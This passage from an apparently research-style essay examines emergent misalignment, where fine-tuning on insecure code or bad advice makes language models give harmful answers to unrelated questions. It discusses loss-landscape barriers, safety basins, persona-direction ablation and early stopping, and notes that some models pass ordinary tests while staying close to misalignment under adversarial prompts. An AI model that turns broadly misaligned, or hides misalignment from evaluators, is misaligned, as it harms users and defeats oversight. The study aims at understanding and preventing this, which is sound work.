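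A purely narrow solution, (0, 3), has the same loss. The value of 2*g* + *n* is 3 everywhere on the line between it and the broad solution, (1.2, 0.6), so there is no barrier. Training reaches the broad solution because it is closer to the start, at a distance of 1.3 compared with 3 for the narrow solution. Real models are not linear and might have a barrier, but broad misalignment can occur without one.

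### What training runs show

In large models, the narrow behaviour often appears before the broad one. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints from runs of about 40 steps to find the last one in each run that was not significantly less aligned than the secure-code version. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned between 75 and 100 per cent of the insecure-code task by this checkpoint, averaging 93 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the checkpoint came at step 8, and alignment fell sharply afterwards.

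These checkpoints may not have low enough training loss to count as narrow solutions. A model can already write insecure code while its loss is still falling, as in the two-weight example and in grokking. If so, the early checkpoint lies on a slope that leads down to the broad solution. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that the checkpoint is fully aligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules to look for alternative solutions. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. Raising the rate can move the weights out of one minimum and perhaps into another.

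They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment on other questions than the other. Such a pair would suggest that the better-aligned run had found a narrower solution. The largest difference in alignment was small, and it shrank as they added evaluation questions, as expected if it came from sampling noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as training loss fell, and the choice of schedule had little effect on this relationship.

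Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may share one minimum or may have reached different minima that all produce broad misalignment. They did not measure the loss between runs, which would have helped distinguish these cases. The result is also weak evidence about whether a narrow solution exists, because every run minimised the same loss on the same advice, and that loss did not favour good answers on other subjects.

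There is other evidence that training favours the broad solution. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, using measures of efficiency and stability. In general, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights gives a low loss, and stable if disturbing the weights raises the loss only a little. Either property could explain why gradient descent favours a solution, but neither measures the loss between two solutions. In the two-weight model, the broad solution is more efficient even though there is no barrier between it and the narrow one.

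### Slices through the safety landscape

Other researchers have mapped safety directly, by changing a model's weights along a line and testing its behaviour at each point. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) does this along random directions and along the line from LLaMA2-7B to its chat version, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The paper introduced the term "safety basin" for a region around an aligned model in which safety stays nearly constant. This differs from a basin in the sense of a set of solutions joined by barrier-free lines, because it surrounds a single model and is defined by a safety score instead of the training loss.

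Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to emergent misalignment. They computed the direction of the fine-tuning gradient for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, once on Betley's insecure code and once on the secure code. They then moved the weights in a straight line along each direction and tested the model on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The region of safe behaviour was clearly narrower in the insecure direction, while the region of normal MMLU performance was similarly wide in both. A model moving in the insecure direction can therefore lose its safety while keeping its general ability.

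Chen and colleagues call this a clear geometric explanation of emergent misalignment, but the experiment shows only that safety is fragile along the gradient at the starting weights. It doesn't show why fine-tuning on code affects safety at all, and a real training run can turn away from that direction after a few steps. AdvBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Qwen2.5-7B is also far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code.

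A single slice also reveals little about the rest of the landscape. A barrier on one line does not rule out a curved path around it, and a region that looks wide along one line may be narrow along another. Chen and colleagues' slices start at the original aligned model, so they cannot show whether a barrier separates a narrow solution from a broad one.

Random slices are especially easy to misread. Chen and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-7B stays safe under random changes with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. Over seven billion weights, such a change has a total length of about 251, but it moves the model only about 0.003 in any one chosen direction. In one of their runs, fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights by a total of only 0.071, but this could be more than 20 times as far as the random change moves them in the direction that matters for safety. A fine-tuned model within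 a distance of 251 is therefore not guaranteed to be safe. *AsFT* (2025) supports this point for Llama-2-7B, which stayed safe much farther along the direction of its alignment training than along directions from harmful fine-tuning.

The sharp edges of these regions also depend on how performance is measured. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities of answers instead of counting right and wrong ones, the landscape became smooth. They argue that the flatness inside a region is not just an effect of counting, because the model's sentences change there while its final answers stay correct.

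Nadaf tested another landscape explanation, that the weights can drift towards broad misalignment because the loss is unusually flat in that direction, but found the loss steep there. The test used eight directions in weight space derived from the updates of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Along these directions, a loss that measures the model's behaviour rose with the square of the distance, and its total curvature was about seven times that along eight random directions. A small step along a steep direction changes the outputs a lot, which might make it an efficient way to fit the narrow data. But Nadaf did not repeat the test with directions from harmless fine-tuning, which could be equally steep.

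### Has anyone measured the barrier?

No published study appears to have measured the loss barrier between a narrow and a broad solution. The closest work on mixing weights is *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026), which compares how well emergent misalignment and the trained behaviour survive merging. Merging dilutes the change that fine-tuning made. In the two-weight model, halving the broad solution's weights to (0.6, 0.3) keeps the insecure code but restores good answers elsewhere. However, the paper measures behaviour, not loss, and follows one adapter as it is diluted instead of interpolating between a narrow and a broad solution.

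The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Experimenters would fine-tune one model on the narrow data alone until it became broadly misaligned. They would fine-tune a second model from the same starting weights on the same data mixed with good answers on other subjects, which should favour a narrow solution. They would then measure the loss on the narrow data and the rate of misaligned answers to other questions along the line between the two models' weights. For comparison, they would also need several pairs of broadly misaligned models trained with different seeds, since two models that generalise alike can also have a barrier between them.

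The two models share their starting weights, so their hidden units should not need reordering, but the fine-tuning method can still create an artificial barrier. Schreiber and Goldstein, Zhang and colleagues, and Nadaf all used LoRA, which freezes each original matrix *W* and trains two small matrices whose product is added to it, giving *W* + *BA*. *B* and *A* have the same invertible symmetry as the paired matrices in an attention head, so two runs could make the same change to the model with very different factors. Averaging the factors separately could then give a useless result, so the experimenter should interpolate the products instead.

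Existing runs could provide a first test. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.06 points of alignment on a ten-point scale with one seed and a statistically insignificant 0.99 points with the other. A barrier between these two runs would resemble the one Juneja and colleagues found between BERT runs with different strategies. But the two seeds may differ only by chance, so a pair that includes a deliberately narrow model would be a better test.

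### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

Nadaf's main experiment acted on features and did not use connectivity. It tested the idea that a model represents what kind of person is writing, and that bad advice on one subject shifts this representation for every subject. To find the representation, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply after two different descriptions of its author, one reckless and the other cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf repeated this for code, medicine, finance and sport, and found a small set of directions that the four subjects largely shared.

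Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of unit length and *h* is the vector of activations, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow (I - UU^{\top})\,h.$$

Removing the persona directions reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 to 0.0 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, raised the rate from 0 to as much as 45.4 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the directions help cause misaligned answers in this model. However, the random directions probably carried less of the model's activity, so the control does not rule out that removing any heavily used part of the activations would also lower the rate.

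The intervention did not produce a narrow solution. The model's score for learning the narrow bad behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score uses the same alignment ratings as the test for broad misalignment, so anything that improves all answers will lower it. Nadaf also suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may be part of the persona, in which case blocking the persona would also block the reckless advice.

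Slow learning is another possible explanation. In the two-weight model, blocking *g* leaves only *n* to learn the task, so the insecure-code score takes five times as many steps to reach the same level. A run of ordinary length could end before the narrow behaviour appeared. Training the blocked model for longer, and testing the narrow behaviour with a separate measure, would help distinguish these explanations.

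The intervention's effect also depends on where it is applied. Removing the persona directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations had almost no effect, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the change. Removing them from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment. Nadaf also edited the weights after training to remove the directions, but the same small push along them brought the misalignment back. Restricting where the weights can move therefore does not guarantee control over what the model represents.

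### What a connectivity method would have to add

The persona intervention prevents broad misalignment but loses the trained task, so a connectivity method would be useful if it could prevent the misalignment and keep the task. On insecure code, it would have to compete with simpler methods that already do both fairly well. Stopping training early preserved at least 90 per cent of task performance in five of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven misaligned runs. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints they could not access, lowering the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of task performance.

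Bad medical advice is a harder case. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on it became misaligned, on average after learning 39 per cent of the task. Early stopping never prevented misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of what the models learned of the task. Part of the problem is that the alignment questions also concern harm and safety, so a model that gives dangerous medical advice should do badly on some of them. A test of any new method would need to separate these questions from ones on unrelated subjects.

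CBFT would need a different design here because it creates a barrier to the starting solution, and the starting model is the well-behaved one. A trainer could first produce a broadly misaligned model and then look for a second solution with a barrier to it. This fails in the two-weight model, as it does in the linear model of shape and cue, because the convex loss rules out a barrier. Whether it could work in a real model depends on the barrier that nobody has measured.

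Another option is to keep the fine-tuned model connected to the original on ordinary questions, by training the networks along the line between the two models' weights to answer those questions well. This requires examples of good answers, which a trainer could instead mix into the fine-tuning data. A fair test would give both methods the same examples, to show whether training along the line works better than mixing them in.

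Any such method would also need to be tested for whether it hides misalignment instead of removing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. A model can therefore pass ordinary questions and still be close to broad misalignment.
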